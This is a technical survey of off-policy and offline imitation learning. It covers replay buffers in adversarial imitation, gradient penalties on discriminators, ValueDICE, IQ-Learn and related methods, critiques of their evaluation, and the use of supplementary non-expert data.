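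The proof relies on the policy changing slowly. Each update penalises distance from the previous policy, so two consecutive policies differ by at most an amount proportional to 1/√K. The proof also assumes finite numbers of states and actions, episodes of fixed length, unlimited expert demonstrations and equal weight for each of the N policies. The learner computes its values from an estimated model of the environment, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. An appendix extends the result to certain linear models. DAC is very different from this setting because it uses neural networks, continuous actions and a buffer with data from every policy since the first. Chen and colleagues note that keeping all the data, N = K, still works in practice, but their proof doesn't cover this case.

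They also show that any mixture of occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some single policy. The buffer therefore gives a more precise estimate of a slightly wrong policy. According to the bound, the best window is proportional to (|S| / (H|A|m))^(1/3), so reuse helps most when there are many states, and less when episodes are long or there are many actions.

In their experiments, the on-policy and off-policy versions share the same policy update and differ only in the data used for the reward. This isolates the effect of reuse better than comparing DAC with GAIL, which differ in several ways. The first task was to cross an empty square room on a grid. With N = 32, the learner matched the expert after about 1,000 environment steps in rooms of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 9 × 9 squares. With N = 1, it needed all 10,000 steps to match the expert in the smallest room and fell short in the other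 two. With a window of four policies, it took longer in larger rooms, which fits the theory's prediction that the best window grows with room size. But the predicted growth is only a factor of about 1.4 between the smallest room and the largest, and the experiment is too coarse to test that.

On three MuJoCo locomotion tasks, every window above N = 1 did better than N = 1. Very large windows brought no significant further gain, and the best size varied by task without a clear pattern. Orsini and colleagues found that the discriminator's negative examples should come from as large a buffer as possible, and that never deleting anything from the learner's buffer was better in most of their environments.

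The failure in the two-action example is therefore possible but doesn't seem to dominate on standard benchmarks. One reason may be that old data also steadies training. Blondé and colleagues observe that the buffer's mixture may change less between updates than the policy does, because successive mixtures overlap. They add that the small random batches the discriminator trains on can still differ a lot.

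### A changing reward in a changing target

A critic bootstraps, meaning it trains towards targets that contain its own estimates. Combining bootstrapping with neural networks and off-policy data can make these estimates diverge, even when the reward is known and fixed. Researchers call this combination the "deadly triad".

The usual remedy is a target network, the slowly updated copy of the critic that DAC also uses. After each update, the algorithm moves the copy's parameters w̄ slightly towards the critic's parameters w:

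w̄ ← (1 − τ) · w̄ + τ · w

Sen and Bhatnagar give τ = 0.001 as an example. At that rate, if the critic did not change, the copy would cover about 63% of the distance to it in 1,000 updates. Because the copy changes so slowly, the critic can train towards a nearly fixed target.

In adversarial imitation, the slow copy steadies only part of the target. It provides the value of the next state, but the reward comes from the newest discriminator and can change immediately. Errors in the reward also add up across steps. If the discriminator overrates every step by 0.1, the value will be about 10 too high with a discount factor of 0.99.

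Blondé and colleagues tried to stabilize the critic by rescaling its values with running statistics of past returns. This never helped, and it significantly worsened results on Hopper and Walker. They suspect the statistics carried outdated rewards into the new targets and slowed the critic's adjustment.

Sen and Bhatnagar attribute part of GAIL's instability to the interaction of policy, critic and discriminator, so their method uses constant rewards instead of a discriminator. Its scores still swing widely during training, which must have another cause. They tested only the whole method, on one task and against GAIL alone, so it is hard to tell how much each part contributed. To reduce the swings, they propose updating the actor on-policy and the critic off-policy.

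Fresh data doesn't stop the reward from changing either. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) examines a discriminator for motion imitation that trains alongside an on-policy learner. The experiment paused the policy while the discriminator kept training, so that any further change in the reward came from the discriminator alone. The discriminator's rewards were unstable and uneven. After a policy update, the learner may also reach states that neither the expert's data nor its own earlier data covered, where the discriminator's output is arbitrary.

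### Why the reward has to vary smoothly

A discriminator that has memorised the demonstrations gives high scores to the demonstrated state-action pairs and low scores to their close neighbours, so the reward has narrow peaks. According to Blondé and colleagues, GAIL can tolerate some of this because it sums rewards over long rollouts, which reduces the effect of any single peak. An off-policy critic learns from one or a few steps at a time, so it reproduces the peaks in its value estimates, and the actor then moves towards them.

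They argue that the reward should be Lipschitz-continuous, which means that there is a limit k to how much it changes per unit of change in the state and action. To encourage this, DAC and SAM add a gradient penalty to the discriminator's loss:

λ · E[(‖∇D(s,a)‖ − 1)²]

The gradient norm ‖∇D‖ measures how steeply D changes at a point. Blondé and colleagues set λ to 10 and applied the penalty at random points on the straight lines between expert pairs and buffer pairs. A version that penalised only slopes above 1 worked about as well, so only the upper limit seems to matter.

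Their ablations used SAM with ten demonstrations or fewer, and five base seeds. Without the penalty, the learner earned hardly any reward. It did better with spectral normalisation, which limits the size of the network's weight matrices, or label smoothing, which replaces the label 1 for expert pairs with a random number around 1, but it still scored far below the expert. With the penalty, the learner came close to the expert's score, and adding label smoothing made little difference. The penalty mattered much less only on the easiest task, balancing a double pendulum.

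On-policy GAIL, by contrast, reached its best scores without the penalty, and on Ant and HalfCheetah it reached them sooner than with it. The penalty did help on the humanoid, the hardest task. This contrast supports the explanation that bootstrapping makes peaks in the reward so harmful.

Smoothing the critic alone wasn't enough. All these runs used TD3's target policy smoothing, which adds noise to the next action in the critic's target so that similar actions get similar values, but the runs without a gradient penalty still failed. Using a reward fixed before training didn't help either. Random expert distillation does this by scoring each state-action pair on its similarity to the demonstrations, and its learners only stayed upright until time ran out.

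Blondé and colleagues also tried applying the penalty at random points around the expert's pairs, or around the learner's. Both versions recovered most of the lost performance, but applying the penalty along lines between expert and learner pairs gave higher and steadier scores. Blondé and colleagues suggest that this creates a gradual slope from the learner's behaviour to the expert's. However, the random offsets were so large that the first two versions covered nearly the same region, which makes the comparison less clear.

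### What a smooth reward does to the values

A smooth reward also limits how sharply the true value function can vary. Take a deterministic environment and policy, and a reward that changes by at most δ per unit of change in the state and action. Suppose that one step of the environment, followed by the policy's next choice, multiplies any small difference by at most c. After k steps, a difference of one unit has grown to at most cᵏ units. Over an infinite horizon, Q therefore changes per unit by at most

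δ · (1 + γc + (γc)² + …) = δ / (1 − γc)

provided that γc is below 1.

Blondé and colleagues give a tighter bound, δ/√(1 − γ²C), where C plays the role of c². Their proof wrongly assumes that the squared length of a sum of vectors never exceeds the sum of their squared lengths, which is false for vectors that point the same way. For example, if the state never changes, the reward is δ times the state and γ is 0.9, then the value changes by 10δ per unit of state, but their bound is only 2.3δ.

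Their broader conclusion still holds. With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.95, the corrected limit is about 17δ. With c = 1.05, small differences grow faster than discounting shrinks them, and after 100 steps the limit is nearly 1,200δ. Blondé and colleagues call this "compounding variations". A gradient penalty can reduce δ, but c depends on the environment and the policy. If a walking robot is close to tipping over, leaning slightly more can make it fall, so its value function may be steep even if the reward is smooth.

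The bound applies to the true value function, not the critic's estimate, and requires the reward to be smooth along the whole trajectory. The penalty encourages smoothness only near the points where the algorithm applies it.

The penalty also acts on D, but the critic learns from a reward computed from D, which can be much steeper. When D is 0.01, as it often is early in training, −log(1 − D) is about as steep as D, but log D is a hundred times as steep. Blondé and colleagues think this explains their poor results with log D. *PDM* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a method for training legged robots, instead penalises the gradient of log D − log(1 − D), from which it computes the reward.

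### Is the gradient penalty necessary?

Blondé and colleagues concluded that off-policy adversarial imitation needs the gradient penalty, but they tested it with essentially one set of hyperparameters. Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten combinations of task and demonstrations, varying dozens of settings at random. Spectral normalisation did best overall. The gradient penalty came slightly behind, level with two standard regularisers from supervised learning, dropout and weight decay. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay keeps the network's weights small. Both dropout and weight decay needed unusually strong settings, including a dropout rate of 75% in the hidden layers.

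Learners did very well with no explicit regulariser on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant, which were among the tasks where Blondé and colleagues had seen training fail without a gradient penalty. The discriminator's learning rate probably explains much of the disagreement. Without a regulariser, the best rate was one millionth, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rates for the reinforcement learner. A discriminator that learns this slowly has less chance to overfit, and Orsini and colleagues suspect the low rate acts as a regulariser.

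In response, Blondé and colleagues argue that dropout and weight decay also make a network smoother, though less directly. This is plausible and consistent with their main idea, but it weakens the claim that the gradient penalty itself is necessary. It is safer to conclude that something has to keep the discriminator from becoming too sharp, and that a low learning rate can be enough.

Orsini and colleagues judged each option by the 95th percentile of its runs, which is roughly the result to expect from the best of 13 random configurations. Thirteen training runs are easy to do in a simulator but not on a physical robot. Results with the gradient penalty, dropout, weight decay and spectral normalisation were all fairly insensitive to the discriminator's learning rate, so any of them is a better choice than no regulariser when only a few tuning runs are possible.

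In two tasks with a simulated five-fingered hand, opening a door and hammering a nail, regularisers, smaller discriminators and lower learning rates helped learners trained on human demonstrations more than those trained on another program's demonstrations. The best regulariser for the human data was a loss that treats the learner's steps as unlabelled instead of as negative examples. In the MuJoCo experiments of Blondé and colleagues, which used demonstrations from trained programs, the same kind of loss had kept the learner from reaching the expert's level.

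Human data can also be too easy to distinguish from the robot's movements. Zhang and colleagues start from recordings of human motion, which engineers have to map onto a robot's body. The mapping can leave feet that slide or sink into the ground, and the discriminator can use these flaws to identify the recordings, however well the robot moves. Its scores for the two groups then stay far apart, and the reward no longer shows the learner how to improve, a problem researchers call saturation.

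Zhang and colleagues avoid early saturation of the discriminator by training a second policy to follow the recordings in simulation and using its movements as the expert's examples. In simulation, the discriminator's scores converged without saturating early. A physical robot trained this way climbed obstacles and performed a flip on command. Some randomness in the movements kept the discriminator from overfitting, but too much made its reward less informative. Their method trains on fresh data, so saturation can also occur without replay.

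### From frequency ratio to reward

Most of these remedies change how the discriminator estimates the ratio ρ_E/ρ_π. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, look instead at the formula that turns this ratio into a reward. The formula also determines how a stale buffer affects the learner. For the two-action example, four common formulas give these rewards, with h short for log D − log(1 − D):

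| Reward | Action A, stale buffer | Other action, stale buffer | Both actions, fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | +1.48 | −1.03 | 0 |
| −log(1 − D) | +1.68 | +0.31 | +0.69 |
| log D | −0.21 | −1.34 | −0.69 |
| −h · eʰ | −6.46 | +0.37 | 0 |

The first three push the policy towards A, and h pushes hardest. The last formula, FAIRL, pushes the policy strongly away from A. It is meant to reward the learner for slightly exceeding the expert's frequency and to penalise it steeply where the expert's frequency is much higher. In the stale buffer, the expert's frequency on A seems much higher than the learner's, although the current policy has already caught up. Orsini and colleagues found that FAIRL did much worse than the other three, mainly with off-policy learners. They suspect the cause is the very large values that the exponential can produce, and a stale buffer could be one source of them.

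Researchers still disagree about which of the other formulas is best. Blondé and colleagues got by far their best results with −log(1 − D). Orsini and colleagues, using DAC's absorbing states, found that h worked best for demonstrations from trained programs and −log(1 − D) for human demonstrations.

Chirra and colleagues had a language model search for a better formula. The model started from the four in the table, written as program code, and repeatedly combined the more successful candidates. The researchers scored each candidate by training a policy with it and measuring the Wasserstein distance between the policy's behaviour and the expert's. The search used only one simple video game, but the winning formula, DAIL, outperformed the established ones on other games and on simulated robots, averaged over 16 seeds. It also worked with a policy-learning algorithm that the search hadn't used.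 However, the main experiments trained policies with PPO on fresh data and kept a gradient penalty on the discriminator, so they provide little evidence about how well DAIL works with an old replay buffer.

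## Can a policy match the expert's behaviour using demonstrations alone?

GAIL and DAC compare the expert's behaviour with the learner's, so they need samples of both. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson, 2019) rewrites the comparison so that it needs no samples from the learner. The resulting method, ValueDICE, can therefore train on demonstrations alone.

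Behaviour cloning (BC) can do that too, but ValueDICE's objective, like GAIL's, also takes into account which states the learner reaches. If that advantage holds without interaction, an offline learner could return to the expert's path after a mistake without having practised doing so.

### How ValueDICE removes the learner's samples

The derivation starts from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two occupancy measures. Each occupancy measure here carries an extra factor of 1 − γ, which makes its values add up to 1:

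KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) = E_π[log(ρ_π(s,a) / ρ_E(s,a))]

The average runs over the pairs that the learner produces, and it is zero only if the two occupancy measures are equal. Nobody knows the ratio inside the logarithm, so the next step replaces it with a search over functions x. This is the Donsker–Varadhan form of the divergence:

KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) = max over x of { E_π[x(s,a)] − log E_E[exp x(s,a)] }

The best x is the logarithm of the ratio of the learner's probability to the expert's, plus any constant. If there are only two state-action pairs, and the expert produces each half the time while the learner produces them 90% and 10% of the time, the best x is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 for the first pair and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 for the second. The learner's average of x is then 0.37, the expert's term is log 1 = 0, and the difference of 0.37 is the KL divergence. Setting x to 0 everywhere would give 0, which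 underestimates the divergence.

So far this is much like GAIL, with x in the role of the discriminator, and the average over the learner's pairs still requires rollouts. To get rid of it, Kostrikov and colleagues express x through another function, ν:

x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γ · E[ν(s′,a′)]

The next state s′ comes from the environment's transition rule and the next action a′ from the learner's policy. If Bν denotes the discounted next value, the equation becomes x = ν − Bν. This is the recursion for Q values solved for the reward, with x as the reward and ν as the value function. Every bounded x has a matching ν, so searching over ν instead of x still covers every bounded x.

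Now take the average of x over the learner's rollouts. If νₜ stands for the expected value of ν at step t, the average is

(1 − γ) · [(ν₀ − γν₁) + γ(ν₁ − γν₂) + γ²(ν₂ − γν₃) + …] = (1 − γ) · ν₀

Each later value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the starting value remains. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. An average over everything the learner does has become an average over starting states and the policy's first action in them. The divergence is now

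max over ν of { (1 − γ) · E[ν(s₀,a₀)] − log E_E[exp(ν(s,a) − γ · E[ν(s′,a′)])] }

and training adjusts the policy to make this maximum as small as possible. The formula needs the expert's transitions (s,a,s′), some starting states, and the actions that the current policy would choose in those states. The policy network can supply these actions without anyone carrying them out.

ValueDICE has no separate reward. The optimal ν(s,a) is the discounted sum of log(ρ_π/ρ_E) from that pair onwards, so it works like a critic for a cost. It is high where the learner will go on to visit state-action pairs more often than the expert does, and the policy update favours actions with low ν.

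A few demonstrations provide few starting states, so Kostrikov and colleagues treat every demonstrated state as a possible start. This leaves the ideal solution unchanged because an expert should act like one wherever the episode begins. They also put a gradient penalty on ν and an orthogonal regulariser on the policy network. The regulariser discourages the rows of the network's weight matrices from duplicating one another.

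### Adding the buffer to both sides

Demonstrations alone tell ν little about the rest of the environment. When the learner is allowed to act, ValueDICE can add the steps in its replay buffer. It adds them to the learner's side and the expert's side in equal measure, and minimises

KL((1 − α) · ρ_π + α · ρ_B ‖ (1 − α) · ρ_E + α · ρ_B)

where ρ_B is the buffer's distribution and α is 0.1. The two mixtures are equal exactly when ρ_π equals ρ_E, whatever the buffer contains.

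DAC has no such guarantee because it compares the expert with the buffer instead of with the learner. In the earlier two-action example, the expert and the policy both picked action A 70% of the time, and A made up 16% of the buffer. ValueDICE would compute 0.9 · 0.70 + 0.1 · 0.16 = 0.646 for both the expert and the policy, so it would not push the policy to change.

*SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) disputes this. It argues that because the divergence between the mixtures is at most 1 − α times the original divergence, minimising it may not recover the expert's policy. The inequality is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, since the mixture divergence still reaches zero only at the expert's occupancy measure. Mixing does make the objective less sensitive, because the same mismatch produces a smaller divergence.

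Setting α to 0 removes the buffer and makes ValueDICE an offline method.

### Finding the way back

Kostrikov and colleagues use a toy problem to show what they hope to gain over BC. Its states form a ring, and in each state the learner can move one place clockwise or counter-clockwise. The demonstrations cover only states 0, 1 and 2, so BC has no data for the other states. ValueDICE learned a policy for the whole ring. From any state, the policy moves to states 1 and 2 and then alternates between them, which comes close to the expert's occupancy measure.

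The demonstrations don't record what either action does on the far side of the ring, so a learner must get that information elsewhere. Kostrikov and colleagues say the buffer provides it. The buffer's steps give ν values outside the demonstrations, and the policy can learn from these values to return after a deviation.

*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example with episodes of 100 steps. Half the time, the right first action leads to a state that the single demonstration never visits. Only one particular action leads back from there. BC learned the wrong action in that state and averaged a reward of 54, while SQIL and the paper's new method, also called IQ-Learn, both scored 100. Both had taken steps in the environment, so they could find out which action leads back. The example makes a good case for learning from transitions, but it doesn't show that demonstrations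 alone are enough.

### IQ-Learn: one function for reward and policy

ValueDICE trains ν and the policy against each other, and such contests can be unstable. IQ-Learn avoids the contest by learning a single function Q, from which both a policy and a reward follow:

- V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)
- π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))
- r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ · E[V(s′)]

If a state has two actions with Q values of 2 and 0, then V is 2.13 and the policy picks the actions with probabilities 0.88 and 0.12. If the better action leads to a state with V = 1.5 and γ is 0.99, the reward for that action is about 0.5. This policy is optimal for this reward, provided that the learner also gets a bonus for keeping its actions random, so there is no need to search for the policy separately.

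Training looks for the Q that maximises

E_E[φ(r(s,a))] − (1 − γ) · E[V(s₀)]

One choice for φ is r − r²/(4c), with c a positive constant. The expert's average pushes up the rewards along the demonstrations, and the squared term in φ stops them from growing without limit. The starting-state term equals the learner's expected return, including its bonus for randomness, by the telescoping argument. A good Q therefore gives the expert a high return and other policies a low one. The objective has a single peak when the problem is small enough for a table of Q values. For continuous actions, where the sum in V is hard to compute, IQ-Learn trains a separate actor to approximate the policy.

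In practice, estimating V only at the starting states led to overfitting. Garg and colleagues replace the starting-state term with the average of V(s) − γV(s′) over other data, which telescopes to the same value for any policy's rollouts. The online variant takes half of these transitions from a replay buffer and half from the demonstrations. The offline variant takes all of them from the demonstrations. The two terms containing γV(s′) then cancel, and training minimises

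E_E[V(s) − Q(s,a)] + (1/(4c)) · E_E[(Q(s,a) − γV(s′))²]

The left-hand part is BC's loss, because V(s) − Q(s,a) equals −log π(a|s). Offline IQ-Learn adds the rest, a penalty on large rewards that ties the Q value of each demonstrated action to the value of the next state.

The offline IQ-Learn loss, which adds a penalty to the BC loss, is easy to minimise when the set of actions is finite and the expert always acts the same way in the same state. Neither the BC loss nor the penalty can be negative, and a policy that copies the expert in every demonstrated state can bring both arbitrarily close to zero by giving the expert's action a Q value of 0 and every other action a very low one. The penalty therefore adds nothing to BC when the Q values are stored in a table. If offline IQ-Learn does better than BC with a neural network, the reason must be that the penalty changes how the network generalises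 to states outside the demonstrations.

Including the next state in the penalty does seem to stabilise training. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, Garg and colleagues trained offline from one demonstration with γ set to 0.99 and then to 0, which removes the next state from the penalty. Training was stable at 0.99, but at 0 it was unstable and the scores fell sharply.

Their other offline tests cover CartPole, Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) and Lunar Lander. They used one to 15 demonstrations and ten random seeds, and kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration, or every fifth for Lunar Lander. IQ-Learn did much better than BC and offline ValueDICE on all three tasks. With one demonstration, it reached the expert's level on Acrobot and came close on CartPole.

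IQ-Learn's more striking results come from its online variant. On the simulated humanoid with one demonstration, it scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert, 645 for ValueDICE and 381 for DAC. Its inferred total reward per episode had a correlation of 0.99 with the true total on Hopper and 0.67 on the video game Pong. These experiments involved interacting with the environment, so they support IQ-Learn as an off-policy method. The evidence for the offline variant comes from the three small tasks.

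### Smaller repairs and a different approach

The logarithm in ValueDICE's objective makes training biased. Training estimates the expert's average from small batches, and the average of the batches' logarithms differs from the logarithm of the overall average. Suppose exp x is 1 for half of the expert's pairs and 9 for the other half. The correct value is log 5 = 1.61, but batches of one pair each give log 1 = 0 or log 9 = 2.20, which average 1.10. The gradients have a similar bias. Using more batches doesn't remove it, though using larger ones reduces it. Kostrikov and colleagues tried a standard correction and found that it made a negligible difference.

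SoftDICE, by Sun and colleagues, replaces the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, whose formula has no logarithms or exponentials, and rewards the policy for staying somewhat random. It also corrects the telescoping sum for episodes that end, because after T steps a final value remains with weight γᵀ. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that weight is about 0.37 after 100 steps but only 0.00004 after 1,000, so the correction matters mainly when episodes end early, for instance because a robot falls.

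SoftDICE, trained offline on one complete demonstration, reached the expert's level on three of four MuJoCo tasks within 50,000 updates. On Ant and HalfCheetah it stayed near that level, while ValueDICE's scores dropped as training went on. No method succeeded on Walker. Sun and colleagues suggest that biased gradients may have caused ValueDICE's decline. But when they removed the reward for randomness from SoftDICE on Ant, its scores fell in much the same way, even though its gradients were free of that bias. Adding the same reward to ValueDICE didn't solve the problem. The bias may contribute to the decline, but it can't be the whole explanation.

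*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) addresses the instability of training ν and the policy against each other. The method estimates how the previous policy differs from the expert, then improves the policy while penalising it for moving far from the previous one. If the estimate is exact, every improvement on this penalised objective also brings the learner closer to the expert, however large the update. An offline version uses the same change of variables as ValueDICE, and it outperformed both ValueDICE and BC in simulated robot experiments.

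*Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching* (Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar, 2020) takes a different approach to learning from demonstrations alone. It was motivated by medicine, where experimenting on patients is unacceptable. A policy network gives each action a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to all the scores in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged, so BC's loss doesn't determine this number. Jarrett and colleagues use it to model how often each state occurs. They add a term to BC's loss that raises log Σₐ exp(score), the same quantity as IQ-Learn's V(s), in demonstrated states and lowers it in artificial states drawn from the model.

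One test used intensive care records to measure how well energy-based distribution matching (EDM) could predict which of four combinations of antibiotics and ventilator support a patient received. EDM's predictions matched the clinicians' choices 72.0% of the time, compared with 70.7% for offline ValueDICE and 69.6% for BC. These figures measure agreement with clinicians, not whether patients would have done better. On four simulated tasks, EDM matched or beat the other methods, while offline ValueDICE was less consistent than the methods designed for offline use.

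Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Critique of Strictly Batch Imitation Learning* that EDM's model of the states may be unrelated to the states the policy would visit. Adding the same number to every action's score in a state, with a different number for each state, can change the modelled state frequencies arbitrarily without changing the policy or its real behaviour. The model also doesn't include the environment's transition rule. They construct a two-state problem in which EDM's extra term pushes a learner away from the expert's policy after it has matched it. This would happen even with unlimited demonstrations, whereas BC would stay at the expert's policy.

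Jarrett and colleagues had conceded in their paper that only shared parameters connect the policy to the state model, and they later acknowledged in a blog post that there was a problem with their notation. The critique undermines the claim that EDM matches occupancy measures, but not the test results, which could come from the regularising effect of training one network on two related tasks.

### Why does ValueDICE beat BC offline?

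Kostrikov and colleagues reported that offline ValueDICE did better than BC on MuJoCo tasks with a single demonstration. This was surprising because theorists have proved that no offline method can do much better than BC in the worst case. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) reproduced the result in *Rethinking ValueDICE* and looked for its cause.

They first set ValueDICE's discount factor to 0. This removes the next state from the objective, and with it all information about how the environment responds to actions. The remaining objective compares the policy's actions with the expert's in the demonstrated states. If the policy gives any probability to an action that the expert did not take there, ν can grow without limit on that action, and the divergence grows with it. Only a policy that copies the expert in those states avoids this, and its actions in all other states don't affect the objective.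 BC's solution is therefore one of the optima. In the experiments, ValueDICE with a discount factor of 0 could still outperform BC, so its advantage can't depend on knowledge of the environment's dynamics.

Li and colleagues expect the same to hold for larger discount factors but say it is hard to prove, so they analyse a related objective, the sum of the absolute differences between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures at each time step. They assume finite numbers of states and actions, a single demonstration, and a learner that acts at random in undemonstrated states because it has no information about them. They prove that BC's policy is then the unique optimum.

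This is true for deterministic transitions, because copying every action reproduces the demonstration exactly and any other choice in a demonstrated state breaks the match. Li and colleagues state the theorem for random transitions as well, but there it can fail. Suppose that in a ten-step episode the expert's first action reached the second demonstrated state by luck, since that action leads there 10% of the time and otherwise leads to a dead end. Another action leads there every time, and copying the expert works perfectly from then on. Taking this other action mismatches only the first step, while copying the expert throughout leaves each of the nine later steps mismatched 90% of the time. The sum of differences is 2 for the deviation and 16.2 for BC.

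An offline learner cannot discover that exception, because the demonstration doesn't show where the other action leads. Li and colleagues are therefore right in practice that, without interaction, matching occupancy measures gives no guidance in states the expert never visited, which is where BC needs help.

ValueDICE may have scored higher because BC overfitted. BC's policy did well early in training and then got worse, which is a typical sign of overfitting. When Li and colleagues added only weight decay to BC's training, it scored as well as ValueDICE and nearly as well as the expert from a single complete demonstration. ValueDICE performed poorly when they removed its orthogonal regulariser.

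However, regularisation may not explain all of the original gap, because Kostrikov and colleagues had given BC the same regulariser as ValueDICE's policy. Their BC network also learned how much to randomise its actions, using the same hidden layers that learned the actions. Li and colleagues found that this hurts BC badly, and instead used a network that outputs a single action for each state.

BC scores vary a lot between studies. Kostrikov and colleagues found that BC could recover the expert's policy on their MuJoCo tasks with ten demonstrations. Garg and colleagues, also using ten, report that BC scored 1,345 on Hopper, compared with 3,533 for the expert. The two studies used different demonstrations and code, so their results don't contradict each other. But a new method's lead over BC is hard to interpret without knowing which version of BC was used and how carefully it was tuned.

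### Complete and thinned demonstrations

The other half of the explanation is that the MuJoCo locomotion tasks are almost deterministic and their episodes start from nearly the same position. If a kart always started at the same spot and always responded the same way, it could get round the track by replaying the steering commands from one recorded lap. Similarly, in these tasks, a policy that copies every step of a complete demonstration hardly ever leaves the states it has seen, so its errors have little chance to compound.

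Thinning the demonstrations removes this advantage. Keeping every twentieth step of a 1,000-step demonstration leaves 50 state-action pairs, so even a policy that makes no mistakes must pass through many states for which it has no label. Ho and Ermon used data thinned in this way to compare BC with GAIL.

Li and colleagues ran ValueDICE on both kinds of data, with five random seeds:

| Demonstrations | Environment steps | ValueDICE | Method for comparison |
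|---|---|---|---|
| One, complete | None | Near the expert | BC with weight decay: near the expert |
| One, complete | Yes | About the same as without them | DAC: needs more steps |
| Ten, every twentieth step | Yes | Fails | DAC: works |

With a complete demonstration, ValueDICE's learning curves looked much the same whether or not it could act in the environment. It hardly needed environment steps on these tasks, for the same reason that regularised BC doesn't need them, so its apparent sample efficiency has little to do with using those steps well.

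With thinned demonstrations, ValueDICE failed even with environment steps, which should have helped it as they helped DAC. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to optimisation, because DAC has a target network and ValueDICE doesn't. That is plausible, but this comparison can't establish it, because DAC also has a separate discriminator and uses the buffer far more heavily than ValueDICE, which gives it a weight of only 0.1.

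IQ-Learn's offline tests used the thinned demonstrations, so replaying a complete recording can't explain its success. But CartPole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander are small tasks, and the weight-decay result suggests comparing IQ-Learn with well-regularised BC on the same thinned data.

Li and colleagues mainly criticise how imitation learning methods are evaluated. They want researchers to state whether demonstrations are complete or thinned, and to test on tasks with random transitions and varied starting positions. They do not conclude that ValueDICE is weaker than BC, and they expect its ideas to be useful in other algorithms, including ones that learn from supplementary data. BC's worst-case optimality also does not make it the best method for every task.

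*Markov Balance Satisfaction Improves Performance in Strictly Batch Offline Imitation Learning* (2024) combines BC with a condition on how one state-action pair follows another, so it needs neither a reward model nor the matching of occupancy measures. It reports that its method matches or greatly outperforms earlier ones on classic control and MuJoCo tasks and handles unfamiliar states better, but it gives no bounds on how many demonstrations the method needs. The MuJoCo results especially need the checks that Li and colleagues recommend, because one complete demonstration and some weight decay can bring BC close to the expert on those tasks.

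## What can other recorded data add to the demonstrations?

Recordings of an expert driving a kart round a track show how to steer on the expert's line, but not what the expert would do on the grass beside the track or how the kart would respond there. Other people's recordings can at least show how the kart responds. If a poor driver slides onto the grass and eventually finds the way back, each recorded transition is accurate information about the environment, even if the action was a mistake.

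This kind of supplementary data is often easy to collect. *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car company that has a modest amount of data from experienced drivers and a great deal from ordinary ones. Robotics groups also collect many failed or partial demonstrations, but they usually discard a large part of them, according to *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Scalise and colleagues, 2025). The difficulty is learning how the environment works from these recordings without also imitating the poor behavior in them.

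### When does pooling the data hurt?

The simplest approach is to run BC on the demonstrations and the supplementary data together. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) analyzed when this helps in *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset*. When the policy is a table instead of a neural network, BC picks each action in a state as often as it appears in the data for that state. Suppose the demonstrations visit a state 10 times and the expert always picks action A, while the supplementary data visit it 90 times, with A chosen on 18 of them. BC on the demonstrations alone always picks A, but BC on the pooled data picks it only 28% of the time.

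More data of the same kind doesn't fix this. If η is the share of expert recordings in the pool, the bound that Li and colleagues prove on the lost return contains the term

(1 − η) · (expert's return − other policy's return)

If 1% of the recordings come from the expert and the other policy earns half the expert's return, this term is about half the expert's return, however large the dataset. The paper also constructs a problem where the loss is actually this large.

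Pooling does harm when the other policy takes wrong actions in states that the expert visits. In this analysis, wrong actions in other states do no damage, because the demonstrations have no correct labels there to dilute. Pooled BC therefore has the same guarantee as BC on the demonstrations alone if the other policy never enters the expert's states. If the other policy is as good as the expert, its data serve as additional demonstrations.

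Li and colleagues tested both situations on four MuJoCo locomotion tasks, using one demonstration per task. In one test, the supplementary data came from the replay buffer of a reinforcement learner that had quickly reached expert level, and pooling helped a lot. In the other, the data included copies of expert-style recordings with noise added to the actions, so the expert's states were labeled with the wrong actions. Pooling in this test did worse than using the single demonstration alone.

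With neural networks, it is harder to predict whether pooling will help. Training a network on actions in one state also changes its output in similar states, so labels from outside the expert's states can still do harm. Huang and colleagues added undirected "play" data, in which a person moves objects around without completing the task, to demonstrations for robot arms. In five simulated set-ups, BC on the pooled data succeeded at most 2% of the time, while BC on the demonstrations alone succeeded 15% to 19% of the time in four of them. But on a real robot fitting a lampshade, adding play data raised BC's success rate from 17.5% to 45%.

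### Reweighting the recorded actions

A less crude approach keeps all the data but gives better actions more weight. *DemoDICE*, a method by Kim, Seo and colleagues from 2022, derives the weights from an objective with two Kullback–Leibler terms:

KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) + α · KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_U)

The first term is the divergence that ValueDICE minimises. In the second term, ρ_U is the distribution of all the recorded data, including the demonstrations. This term keeps the learner near that data, where there is evidence of what its actions do. The positive constant α sets how strongly it does so.

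The two terms combine once r(s,a) stands for log(ρ_E(s,a)/ρ_U(s,a)). Minimising their sum is then the same as maximising

E_π[r(s,a)] − (1 + α) · KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_U)

This is a reinforcement learning problem with a fixed reward and a penalty for leaving the data. The reward is positive for pairs more common in the expert's behaviour than in the data as a whole. A classifier D, trained once to distinguish the demonstrations from the full dataset, estimates the reward as log D − log(1 − D).

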